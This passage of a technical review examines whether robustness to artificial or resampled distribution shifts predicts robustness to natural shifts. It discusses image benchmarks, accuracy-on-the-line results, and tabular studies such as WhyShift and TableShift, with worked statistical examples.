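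The main problem was therefore that the system gave no answer for some images, which an accuracy figure can hide. A system can be more than 90% accurate on the images it accepts and still be little help to a clinic if it rejects a fifth of the images it receives. The high-quality training images probably contributed to the rejections, as did the developers' choice of threshold. Slow internet connections, which are unrelated to dataset shift, also delayed results at several clinics, and one nurse recalled screening only ten patients in two hours.

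Seven other retinal screening algorithms, from five companies, also did worse than their makers claimed when researchers tested them on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans, the University of Washington reports in *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*.

### Shifts continue after deployment

A model that predicted flu cases from internet searches did very well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as many cases as there were. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Wild-Time*, a collection of five datasets for studying changes over time. The datasets contain yearbook photographs, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of research papers.

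Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. Performance was on average 20% lower than on new examples from the training years. They also updated the models at each step and tested them on the next few periods, which is closer to how companies maintain their systems. The average drop was again 20%.

Some of these changes affect the inputs. In the yearbook photographs, for example, a model has to tell male from female students, whose fashions changed a great deal between 1930 and 2013. Others change the right answer for the same kind of input. Papers with "neural network attack" in the title once belonged mostly to computer security but increasingly appeared under machine learning.

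Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that change gradually, but real shifts can also be sudden. Koh and colleagues mention a model that got worse when a hospital switched electronic record systems, and note that COVID-19 changed which chest X-rays hospitals were taking. Testing a model on one later period shows how well it did then, but not whether its performance will decline gradually or suddenly.

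### A system's use can change its data

Koh and colleagues limited WILDS to data that don't depend on the model, which left out cases such as recommendation systems and fraud detection. A recommendation system influences what people watch, and its developers then use those choices as evidence of what people like. Fraudsters who notice that a detector blocks one trick may try another.

This happened on a small scale in the Thai clinics, where nurses sometimes retook or edited images that the system had rejected. Its rejections therefore affected which images it received next. A fixed dataset has no such effect, because its images stay the same whatever the model does.

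### Many natural shifts do little harm

WILDS (Koh et al.) and Wild-Time (Yao et al.) include only datasets whose shifts caused a large drop in performance, so we can't use either collection to estimate how much a typical natural shift lowers performance.

Koh and colleagues also describe datasets that they considered but left out. One was BDD100K, where models had to recognise the kinds of object in driving scenes. They found no substantial drop in performance for new users, locations, times of day or weather. Other researchers had found drops on this dataset when models had to locate or outline the objects, so the effect of a shift seems to depend on the task as well as the data. For Amazon and Yelp reviews, many of the shifts between product categories, years or users caused only modest drops.

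Another dataset had large performance gaps that turned out not to come from a shift. It records police stops in New York, and the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues set the model to find 60% of all weapons. Of the white pedestrians it flagged, 36% had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. If a mismatch between training and testing had caused this gap, training only on stops of Black pedestrians should have narrowed it, but the figure for Black pedestrians was then 13.1%. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

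One of the rejected datasets did show a drop in performance. The task was to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA, and a protein may attach to the same stretch of DNA in one type of cell but not in another. Koh and colleagues left it out partly because they couldn't train one model that worked for all the cell types, even with data from each. They wanted shifts that a model had some chance of handling. WILDS therefore leaves out some of the hardest shifts as well as the harmless ones, and it may contain too few Y|X shifts in particular.

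### What a resampled test can reproduce

A resampled test can change several factors at once if the dataset records them and contains every relevant combination. For example, with enough satellite images from each region and year, a researcher could train on early images, mostly from the Americas, and test on late ones from Africa. Splitting by date, as Wild-Time does, also captures gradual changes that have already happened.

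Resampling can reproduce the effect of a hidden cause if someone records that cause. In the smoking example, giving smokers a weight of 3 and non-smokers a weight of 1/2 makes the first region's data distribution match the second's exactly. The model still wouldn't receive smoking as an input, so the Y|X shift would be the same as in the real second region. But the researcher would have to know who smokes in the first region and how many people smoke in the second. If nobody has recorded smoking, weights based on coughs alone will match the second region's number of coughs but not its amount of disease.

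Resampling can't reproduce other features of deployed shifts because the original dataset has no examples of them. Reweighting sharp retinal scans can't produce the dark, blurred ones from a busy Thai clinic, and selecting from past voyages can't show how much marine growth a hull will have next year. A researcher could darken and blur the sharp scans, but that is an altered-input shift, and the results may not resemble the clinic's scans.

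Resampling can partly imitate the effects of using a system. Removing every image that the system rejects shows which patients would be left without a result, but it can't show what the photographs would look like if nurses retook them, because those retakes don't exist.

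## What would show that one kind of robustness predicts the other?

An artificial shift doesn't have to reproduce a natural one to be useful. A resampled test with no blurred scans in it might still rank models in the same order as a new hospital would. To find out, researchers can test many models on an artificial shift and a natural one and check whether the results go together. Such a study may support any of three claims, which are easy to confuse:

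- The accuracy claim: models with higher accuracy on the artificial shift also have higher accuracy on the natural one.
- The robustness claim: models that do better on the artificial shift than their standard accuracy would suggest also do better than expected on the natural one. (Standard accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training distribution.)
- The method claim: a training method that improves a model on the artificial shift also improves it on the natural one.

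Someone choosing between two finished models wants the one that will be more accurate in use, but the accuracy claim alone doesn't establish that an artificial test will help them choose. Developers nearly always know the standard accuracy already, and if it would have led them to the same model, they learn nothing new from the artificial test. The robustness claim concerns what the test adds to standard accuracy.

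The method claim matters to a developer who is deciding, for example, whether to train on blurred photographs. Comparing existing models can't settle this claim about cause and effect, because they differ in many ways besides the training method. Suppose that larger networks do better than expected both on blurred photographs and at new hospitals. The robustness claim would then be true, but training a network on blurred photographs might still not improve its performance at a new hospital. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern for blur and brightness changes. Robustness to these changes predicted natural robustness better than robustness to many other alterations did, but training on them produced little natural robustness.

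### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. The first is 80% accurate on the standard test and 75% under a shift, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second model starts 10 points higher but is only 1 point more accurate under the shift, because it loses 14 points and the first loses 5.

To separate robustness from standard accuracy, they define effective robustness as

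ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁(f) is model f's standard accuracy, acc₂(f) is its accuracy under the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. β is estimated from models that were not designed or trained specifically for robustness. An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, however accurate it is.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline out in full:

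β(x) = expit(w logit(x) + b), with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Expit is the inverse of the logit, and w and b come from fitting a straight line to the ordinary models' logit-scaled accuracies. The fraction x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. A straight line through the raw percentages could predict an accuracy above 100%, but this formula cannot. The logit scale also reflects that a percentage point is harder to gain at 95% than at 60%.

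Suppose the fit gives w = 1 and a value of b that halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy would then have odds of 2 to 1 under the shift, or 67% accuracy, and one with 90% would have odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Under this baseline, the first of Taori's two models has an effective robustness of about +8 points and the second about −6.

A training method can raise effective robustness by lowering standard accuracy, so a model with high effective robustness may still perform poorly. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is a model trained with the method and f is the same model without it. The two measures differed sharply for adversarial training, in which a model learns from images with small changes chosen to fool it. On a test that takes the worst result among neighbouring video frames,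 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, were on average 4.3 points above the baseline but 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Conversely, a method that only raises standard accuracy will tend to have positive relative robustness on every shift, artificial or natural, but no effective robustness on any of them. To test the method claim, researchers should train the same model with and without the method, repeat this from several random starting points, and report relative and effective robustness on both the artificial and the natural shift.

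The baseline also depends on the choice of standard test. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, by testing both on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the standard test came from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data, so the baseline predicts a lower score for it under the shift, which makes the model seem more robust.

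Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once. In a similar comparison with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, models trained on ImageNet had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on a newly collected test set when CIFAR-10 was the only standard test. With both standard tests, the average fell to 0.6 points. A poorly matched standard test raises a model's effective robustness on both the artificial and the natural shift, so the two kinds of robustness may appear related even when the models are equally robust.

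### A worked example with four models

Suppose four models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. On the artificial shift, an ordinary model scores 20 points below its standard accuracy. On the natural shift, it scores 10 points below. (Straight lines keep the arithmetic simple here.)

| Standard accuracy | Artificial shift | Expected | Difference | Natural shift | Expected | Difference |
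|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 42 | 40 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
| 70 | 48 | 50 | −2 | 63 | 60 | +3 |
| 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 67 | 70 | −3 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 81 | 80 | +1 |

The correlation between the two columns of shifted accuracy is about 0.97, and the models rank in the same order on both shifts. The accuracy claim therefore holds for these four models, but this alone doesn't show that the artificial test is an excellent guide to natural robustness.

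The differences from expectation are the models' effective robustness, and the correlation between effective robustness on the artificial shift and on the natural one is zero: (2)(−1) + (−2)(3) + (−2)(−3) + (2)(1) = 0. The model with 70% standard accuracy did worse than expected on the artificial shift and better than expected on the natural one, while the model with 80% did worse than expected on both. Knowing how far a model was above or below expectation on the artificial shift doesn't help predict how far it was above or below expectation on the natural one.

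The two shifted scores rise together because both rise with standard accuracy. A developer could have correctly ranked the four models by their accuracy under the natural shift using only the standard test.

### Accuracy on the line

Real models often behave like those in the example. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy under a shift against its standard accuracy. They used a probit scale, which is much like the logit scale but comes from the normal distribution. On many datasets the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, usually well below the line where the two accuracies are equal.

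The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
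| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line but not off it. Pretrained models, which first learn from another dataset, stayed on the usual line for the satellite images but followed a different one for the wildlife camera images.

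These results nearly guarantee the accuracy claim for some pairs of shifts. Standard accuracy accounts for 99.0% of the variation in accuracy on foggy images and 99.7% of the variation on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.2. If the same models produced both fits, the correlation between accuracy on the two sets would have to be at least 0.98, even if fog and new photographs required unrelated skills. Because the models fall so close to the fitted lines, they also hardly differ in effective robustness, which leaves very little variation for an artificial test to predict.

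Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise with a simple mathematical model. There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with spread σ, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. A classifier with weights θ adds up the weighted inputs and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

acc₁ = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

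where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift then changes the spread to γσ and moves the centre to αμ + cΔ, where Δ is a random direction and c is the size of the movement. Putting these into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + c θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

With thousands of input features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then fall on one line with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 80% standard accuracy gets about 72% under the shift, and one with 90% gets about 82%.

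The derivation also suggests that the line should fail if someone chooses Δ to fool particular models, because the last term then no longer vanishes. This is why adversarial tests can behave so differently from other altered-input shifts. The line can also fail if pretraining data contains information about Δ or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds.

Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on altered images. Ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. With this noise, the R² between accuracy on the altered images and standard accuracy was 0.44. When they added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Artificial shifts can therefore differ a great deal in how closely accuracy under them follows standard accuracy, even when both are noise.

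### When the line fails

The clearest exception in Miller's study was Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with slides from several hospitals. Among models with 95% standard accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. The linear relationship between standard and shifted accuracy also doesn't hold in some census data.

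Higher standard accuracy can even go with lower accuracy under a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained Camelyon17 networks, for one to ten passes through the data and from ten random starts. For nearly every network, more training raised standard accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and pushes them to rely on different features.

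Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the downward slopes because of how they chose their models. When the team plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models with ten passes of training, the slopes disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on standard data but very different accuracy on shifted data.

With more usual training methods, they also found inverse correlations to varying degrees in four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and the research-paper titles from Wild-Time. The Camelyon17 evidence is weaker for everyday model choice, because the ordinary models differed very little in standard accuracy and the clearest results needed an unusual training method. But it shows that the model with the best standard score may not be the best one for a new hospital. A good artificial test would be especially valuable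 in such cases, because models with higher standard accuracy tend to do worse on the shifted data.

Wrong labels in the training data are one possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a version of the FMoW satellite images that other researchers had designed, in which the type of building or land use is correlated with the region. They added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Standard and shifted accuracy were negatively correlated among models that fitted every noisy training label, but positively correlated among models trained on clean labels. The correlation was also positive, though weaker, among models that had seen noisy labels but hadn't memorised them all, for example because training stopped early.

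To memorise a wrong label, a model must use some irrelevant detail that sets the example apart. Each such detail may do little harm on the standard test, where it varies as it did in training, but a shift can change many of them at once, and the errors add up. In a simulation where some labels were wrong, more training data kept raising standard accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment used far more label noise than a careful developer would accept. It also added a deliberate spurious correlation, since the noise alone did not reverse the relationship between standard and shifted accuracy.

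*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) questions how much researchers can learn about spurious correlations in general from the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. It derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that this linear relationship disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks examined still had the relationship, so a researcher who uses one of them as the natural shift may learn little about whether a spurious-correlation test predicts anything. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for datasets in which an event such as a pandemic changed the misleading features.

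In the other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. They used some models to find the images and others to check the result. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between standard and shifted accuracy was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on 55,000 of the 71,433 images. On wildlife photographs from a new camera, it was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about 1,000 images (16% of the total).

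The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets and was close to zero for the images that models most often got wrong. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. But the search deliberately looked for negative correlations, so we can't infer from the results how often a real hospital would receive such a mix of patients. In PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 6% of the images. In one version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the overall line is "often" an artefact of averaging. In the published abstract they write that it "can be" one, which fits the mixed results better.

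### How a correlation can mislead

The worked example has only four models, far too few to support conclusions about other models. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.999 for the correlation of 0.97, and from −0.96 to 0.96 for the correlation of zero. With 100 unrelated models, the interval for an observed correlation of zero would be about −0.20 to 0.20. The number of models a study needs also depends on the dataset. On Camelyon17, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues needed 610 models before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%.

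These intervals assume that the models are independent, which they rarely are. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports correlations across 3,000 network designs, but all are vision transformers, so they provide much less evidence about other types of network than 3,000 unrelated models would. Leaving out whole families of network is a useful check. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used some families to find their X-ray subsets and others to test them, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative.

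The correlation between standard and shifted accuracy also depends on how much the models vary in standard accuracy. Suppose models scatter around a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If their standard accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is 0.98. If a researcher includes only the best models, whose standard accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the line and the scatter are the same.

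A wide range can also mislead, because a single correlation can combine groups that behave differently. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares image models' standard accuracy with how well various methods can use them to detect unfamiliar inputs. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different skill from staying accurate under a shift, but the statistical problem is the same. Among models up to the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 (about 76%), most of which had undergone adversarial training, the rank correlation was 0.38. Among more accurate models, it was −0.08.

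Averaging over shifts causes a similar problem. Accuracy under fog follows the line almost perfectly and accuracy under Gaussian noise doesn't, so a model's mean score over both is a poor guide to either. One alteration in a set of twenty might predict a natural shift well, but averaging it with the other nineteen could hide that. Accuracy may also hide differences between models when one class is rare, since a model can score well by ignoring that class. For this reason, *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, also compares models by macro F1 score, which gives each class equal weight.

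Effective robustness is also hard to measure precisely, because it is a small difference between noisy numbers. One of the video test sets that Taori and colleagues used has 1,109 images, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. Many models differ from the baseline by less than that. If half the variation in effective robustness on each shift is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as about 0.4. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the test sets were too small to show a strong one.

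Noise in the standard test results can also create a correlation. If, by chance, a model scores lower than its true accuracy on the standard test, both baselines predict too low an accuracy for it under shift, and it appears more robust than it is to both the artificial and the natural shift. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the standard test set in two and using one half for each baseline.

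## Do findings from resampled shifts hold for natural shifts in tabular data?

The main evidence on tabular data comes from WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from census and traffic records. It contains six natural shifts and one resampled shift, the census split by age. Under the age shift, models' accuracy on the shifted data followed their accuracy on the original data fairly closely. The link was much weaker when models were trained in one place and tested in another, for example California and Puerto Rico. But a natural shift between two years gave results similar to the age shift, so the type of shift may matter more than whether it is artificial.

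### The WhyShift tests

WhyShift has five datasets. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. A model uses a person's record to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, recently moved house, or have public health insurance. The other two concern traffic, and the model predicts whether a taxi ride will last more than 30 minutes or whether an accident is severe.

For the natural shifts, Liu and colleagues trained models on one state, city or year (the source) and tested them on another (the target). Nearly all of these shifts were mainly Y|X shifts. For comparison, they created a strong covariate shift by resampling the income records of 195,665 Californians. They divided people at age 25, drew 80% of the source from the younger group and reversed the proportions in the target.

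They compared 22 methods and tried 200 settings of each for every pair of source and target, more than 86,000 configurations in total. The methods included logistic regression, neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Others are designed to make models more robust, balance classes or groups, or make predictions fairer.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

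Accuracy can fall because the target has more people whose labels are hard to predict, or because the same kind of person tends to have a different label there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky developed a way to separate the two causes in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), and Liu and colleagues used it on every pair of source and target.

Let P be the source distribution and Q the target distribution. For a model trained on P, let R_P(x) be its expected error on people with inputs x if their labels follow P, and R_Q(x) its expected error if their labels follow Q. Comparing R_P with R_Q makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places. The method therefore defines a shared distribution of inputs,

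S(x) ∝ P(x) Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)),

which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. The increase in error is then the sum of three changes:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle change is the Y|X part, because the inputs stay the same and only the labels change. The other two make up the covariate part, because the inputs change but their link to the labels doesn't. In practice, researchers train a classifier to predict whether a record comes from the source or the target, then use its probabilities to reweight both datasets towards S.

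In the earlier example with age and income, the rule that predicts income from age is wrong for 30% of people in the first region, where half are old, and for 60% in the second, where 80% are old. In the shared distribution, about 68% of people are old. The rule's error on this distribution is 33.7% with the first region's incomes and 54.1% with the second region's. The Y|X part is therefore about 20.5 points of the 30-point increase in error, or 68%. The change in ages accounts for the other 9.5 points.

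Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 census data, with models that predicted whether a person had a job. Namkoong describes some cases in the slides for *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. When the source contained only people aged 25 or under and the target was the general population, the method attributed the drop in performance to the new kinds of people in the target. When a model without education data moved from West Virginia to Maryland, the result was a Y|X shift, because education affects employment.

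If a kind of person appears only in the target data, there are no source labels to compare with, so the method counts any extra error on them as covariate shift, even if Y|X also differs. The split between the two kinds of shift also depends on the model and on which columns the data include. In the West Virginia case, adding education could turn much of the Y|X shift into covariate shift.

### The age shift and the natural shifts compared

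The table shows the seven shifts that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. The drop and the share of it due to covariate shift are for the best configuration of XGBoost, a tree ensemble. The rest of each drop comes from Y|X shift. R² measures how well a line relating source and target accuracy fits all the configurations.

| Prediction | Source and target | Drop in points | Covariate share | R² |
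|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Younger to older Californians (resampled) | 11.2 | 100% | 0.841 |
| Public health insurance | New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 87% | 0.749 |
| Long taxi ride | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 0% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 38% | 0.379 |
| Recent move | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 18% | 0.371 |
| High income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 11% | 0.191 |
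| Severe accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 40% | 0.038 |

R² was 0.841 for the age shift and between 0.038 and 0.511 for the five geographic shifts. A researcher who studied only the age shift might have concluded that accuracy on the line holds in tabular data, but it did not hold for Puerto Rico.

The shift from 2010 to 2017 is natural, but Y|X shift caused only 13% of its drop, and its R² of 0.749 is much closer to that of the age shift than to those of the moves between places. For the same task, predicting public health insurance, the move from Nebraska to Louisiana had an R² of 0.379, and Y|X shift caused 62% of the drop. For income, an earlier version of the paper by Liu and colleagues adds a move from California to South Dakota. Y|X shift caused 65% of that drop, and R² was 0.501, between the values for the age shift and for Puerto Rico.

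The pattern is less clear across tasks. The correlation between R² and the covariate share is about 0.68 across all seven shifts in the table, but about −0.56 among the five shifts between places. The taxi data had no covariate part but the highest R² of those five. The positive correlation therefore depends on the two shifts that were mostly covariate, only one of which was natural.

In Liu and colleagues' plots, source accuracy starts at around 70% for accidents and recent moves, but at around 40% for public insurance and taxi rides. The narrower range could have lowered R² for accidents and recent moves.

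Changes in Y|X accounted for 0% of the drop under the age shift. This share had to be about zero whatever the unrecorded economic factors were, because the models receive each person's age. Liu and colleagues take the result as support for those factors being fairly constant within California, but it is more useful as a check that the method for splitting the drop works.

### What the comparison leaves open

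Liu and colleagues compared how source accuracy relates to target accuracy under different shifts, but they did not correlate robustness to resampled shifts with robustness to natural ones. The R² values don't show whether the two are related either. Even if the same models, with the same standard accuracies, had produced the plots for older Californians and for Puerto Rico, the correlation between their accuracies on the two targets could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.76. To find out, researchers would need to test the same models on both targets and compare their effective robustness.

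Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to this question. For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, they chose each method's settings in several ways. Three used only Californian data and picked the settings with the best average accuracy, the smallest gap between subgroups, or the best accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup. Which of these three they used made no significant difference to accuracy in Puerto Rico, but selecting settings on labelled Puerto Rican data substantially improved both the tree ensembles and the methods designed for robustness.

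Worst-group accuracy tests robustness to resampling. In this experiment, it was no better than average accuracy for choosing a model to use in Puerto Rico. That is fairly direct evidence against relying on it, but only for one natural shift, in which a change in Y|X caused 89% of the drop in performance. Worst-group accuracy might work better for a natural covariate shift.

Other common tests on tabular data also have little Y|X shift. Liu and colleagues took five datasets that researchers often use to compare demographic groups, trained a model on the largest group and tested it on the smallest. For example, in Adult, an older census dataset, they trained on white men and tested on non-white women. They then calculated the relative regret, which is the fraction by which the model's error on the target group exceeds the lowest error a model of the same type could reach there. If the regret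 is zero, training on the target group would not have helped.

In the example with age and income, resampling by age gives a relative regret of zero, because the original rule is still the best. In the second region, the rule's error is 60% and the best possible error is 28%, so the relative regret is about 114%. Liu and colleagues found only a small regret in all five demographic tests. A model may do well on such a test only because the right answers didn't change.

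### How common are Y|X shifts?

Liu and colleagues conclude that Y|X shifts cause most drops in accuracy under natural shifts in tabular data. In their introduction, they report mainly Y|X shift in 80% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In a later section, they give the share as 87.2%, also for 169 pairs.

According to the appendix, however, the 169 pairs are all those in the six natural settings, including pairs with smaller drops. Among pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, Y|X shift caused more than half of the drop in 87.2% and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The paper doesn't say how many pairs had such a large drop, but the number can't be 169, because 147 of 169 is 87.0% and 148 is 87.6%. A total of 47 pairs would fit both percentages, for example, with 41 above one half and 33 above 60%.

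The 80% figure has no stated cut-off for what counts as a large drop. It may cover all 169 pairs, as one of Namkoong's slides presents it, but another slide repeats the restriction to large drops.

Either figure supports the conclusion that Y|X shift was the main problem in these data, but neither is an estimate for tabular data in general. Of the 169 pairs, 150 come from three census tasks, each with a single source state, and the benchmark has no medical data.

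### Resampling on a column the model doesn't receive

Liu and colleagues looked for the groups whose incomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico after accounting for the recorded inputs. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Such jobs often depend on communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so the researchers added a census column on English proficiency. This cut XGBoost's drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, and the other methods improved too. Adding the column made no significant difference in South Dakota.

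This suggests a better resampled test than the split by age. The census also records how well Californians speak English, so a researcher could oversample those with limited English and withhold that column from the model. As with retirement in the earlier example, this could change P(y | x), and it might imitate part of the shift to Puerto Rico. But the researcher would need to suspect that language matters before deploying the model there, and the test would provide little information about South Dakota.

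### TableShift's linear trend

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about accuracy on the line. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting hospital readmission, voting and loan repayment, and found a linear trend between standard and shifted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81.

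This correlation pools all the tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line to each pair of source and target. Pooling can produce a strong correlation because some tasks are easier than others both with and without a shift. For example, suppose three tasks have average standard accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90%, and average shifted accuracies of 50%, 65% and 80%. Suppose also that within each task, the models' standard and shifted accuracies vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation within every task is then zero, but the pooled correlation is about 0.97.

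The two results are therefore compatible. The pooled trend suggests that tasks with high standard accuracy tend to have high shifted accuracy too. But a developer choosing between models for one task needs to know whether the trend holds within that task.

Gardner and colleagues also found that standard accuracy and the change in class proportions together accounted for 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. But the change in class proportions is the same for every model on a task, so although it helps explain why accuracy drops more on some tasks than on others, it can't be used to choose between models.

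TableShift also mixes natural shifts with ones closer to resampling, which makes this comparison harder. Three of its tasks shift between geographic regions, and a well-tuned tree ensemble lost only 1.3 to 2.6 points on them. Other tasks divide one dataset by insurance type, education or body mass index. On TableShift's income task, the drop between regions was only 1.25 points, compared with 10.3 points from California to Puerto Rico in WhyShift. The size of a natural shift evidently depends a lot on which places researchers choose.

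### Training against reweighted data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts resampling into the training itself. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training data. DRO minimises the error under the worst reweighting of those data within some limit:

min over f of max over Q in U(P) of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)].

Here f is the model and U(P) is the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution that the researcher considers close enough to the training distribution P. One version, CVaR-DRO, limits each example's weight to at most 1/α. With α = 20%, the worst case gives weight 5 to the 20% of examples on which the model does worst and weight 0 to the rest.

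If robustness to resampled shifts carried over to natural ones, DRO should help in new places. In WhyShift, DRO was competitive on the resampled age shift but on only two of the six natural shifts, the move from Mississippi to Hawaii and the taxi data. It did worse on the other four. DRO's performance also varied a great deal with its settings.

Differences in base model complicate this comparison. Liu and colleagues combined DRO with neural networks, while most of the balancing and fairness methods used XGBoost. Tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven targets, but they lost about as much accuracy under shift as other methods. Their advantage seems to come from higher standard accuracy, with little or no extra robustness.

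In August 2025, Liu and colleagues revised and retitled the study, which now covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. They report that DRO did no better than ordinary methods, and that the type of model and the way they chose its settings mattered more than the ambiguity set. Gardner and colleagues similarly found that no method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some robustness methods reduced the drop in accuracy under shift but also lowered standard accuracy.

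Namkoong suggests that DRO performs poorly because the reweighted data it treats as the worst case do not resemble the data from real target states. In one experiment, the researchers trained tree ensembles on this worst-case version of the source data. This raised the lowest accuracy among the 50 target states, but it reduced accuracy in most states, and overall accuracy fell sharply.

A smaller ambiguity set might avoid this if it contained only realistic shifts. Namkoong describes attempts to reweight only the columns that differ most between age groups, or to focus on the link between income and insurance coverage for the move from Nebraska to Louisiana. The results varied widely with the choice of columns, and choosing them well requires some knowledge of the real shift.

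### Two tests from 2026

In *CAFE*, Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a method on both artificial and natural shifts. CAFE creates new columns for a table by combining existing ones, and favours columns that seem to cause the outcome. They mainly compared it with GRFG, a similar method that does not use causes. The table shows the percentage of performance each method lost.

| Shift | GRFG | CAFE |
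|---|---|---|
| Added noise, low | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Added noise, medium | 31.8% | 12.8% |
| Added noise, high | 58.7% | 22.1% |
| Income, California to Ohio | 22.1% | 7.8% |
| Employment, California to Texas | 47.8% | 4.9% |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 50.9% | 8.6% |

CAFE lost less performance than GRFG in every test, which gives some support to the method claim. But with only two methods, the rankings under noise and natural shifts could easily agree by chance. The noise tests also used different datasets from the natural-shift tests, and Malarkkan and colleagues don't report a correlation across many methods.

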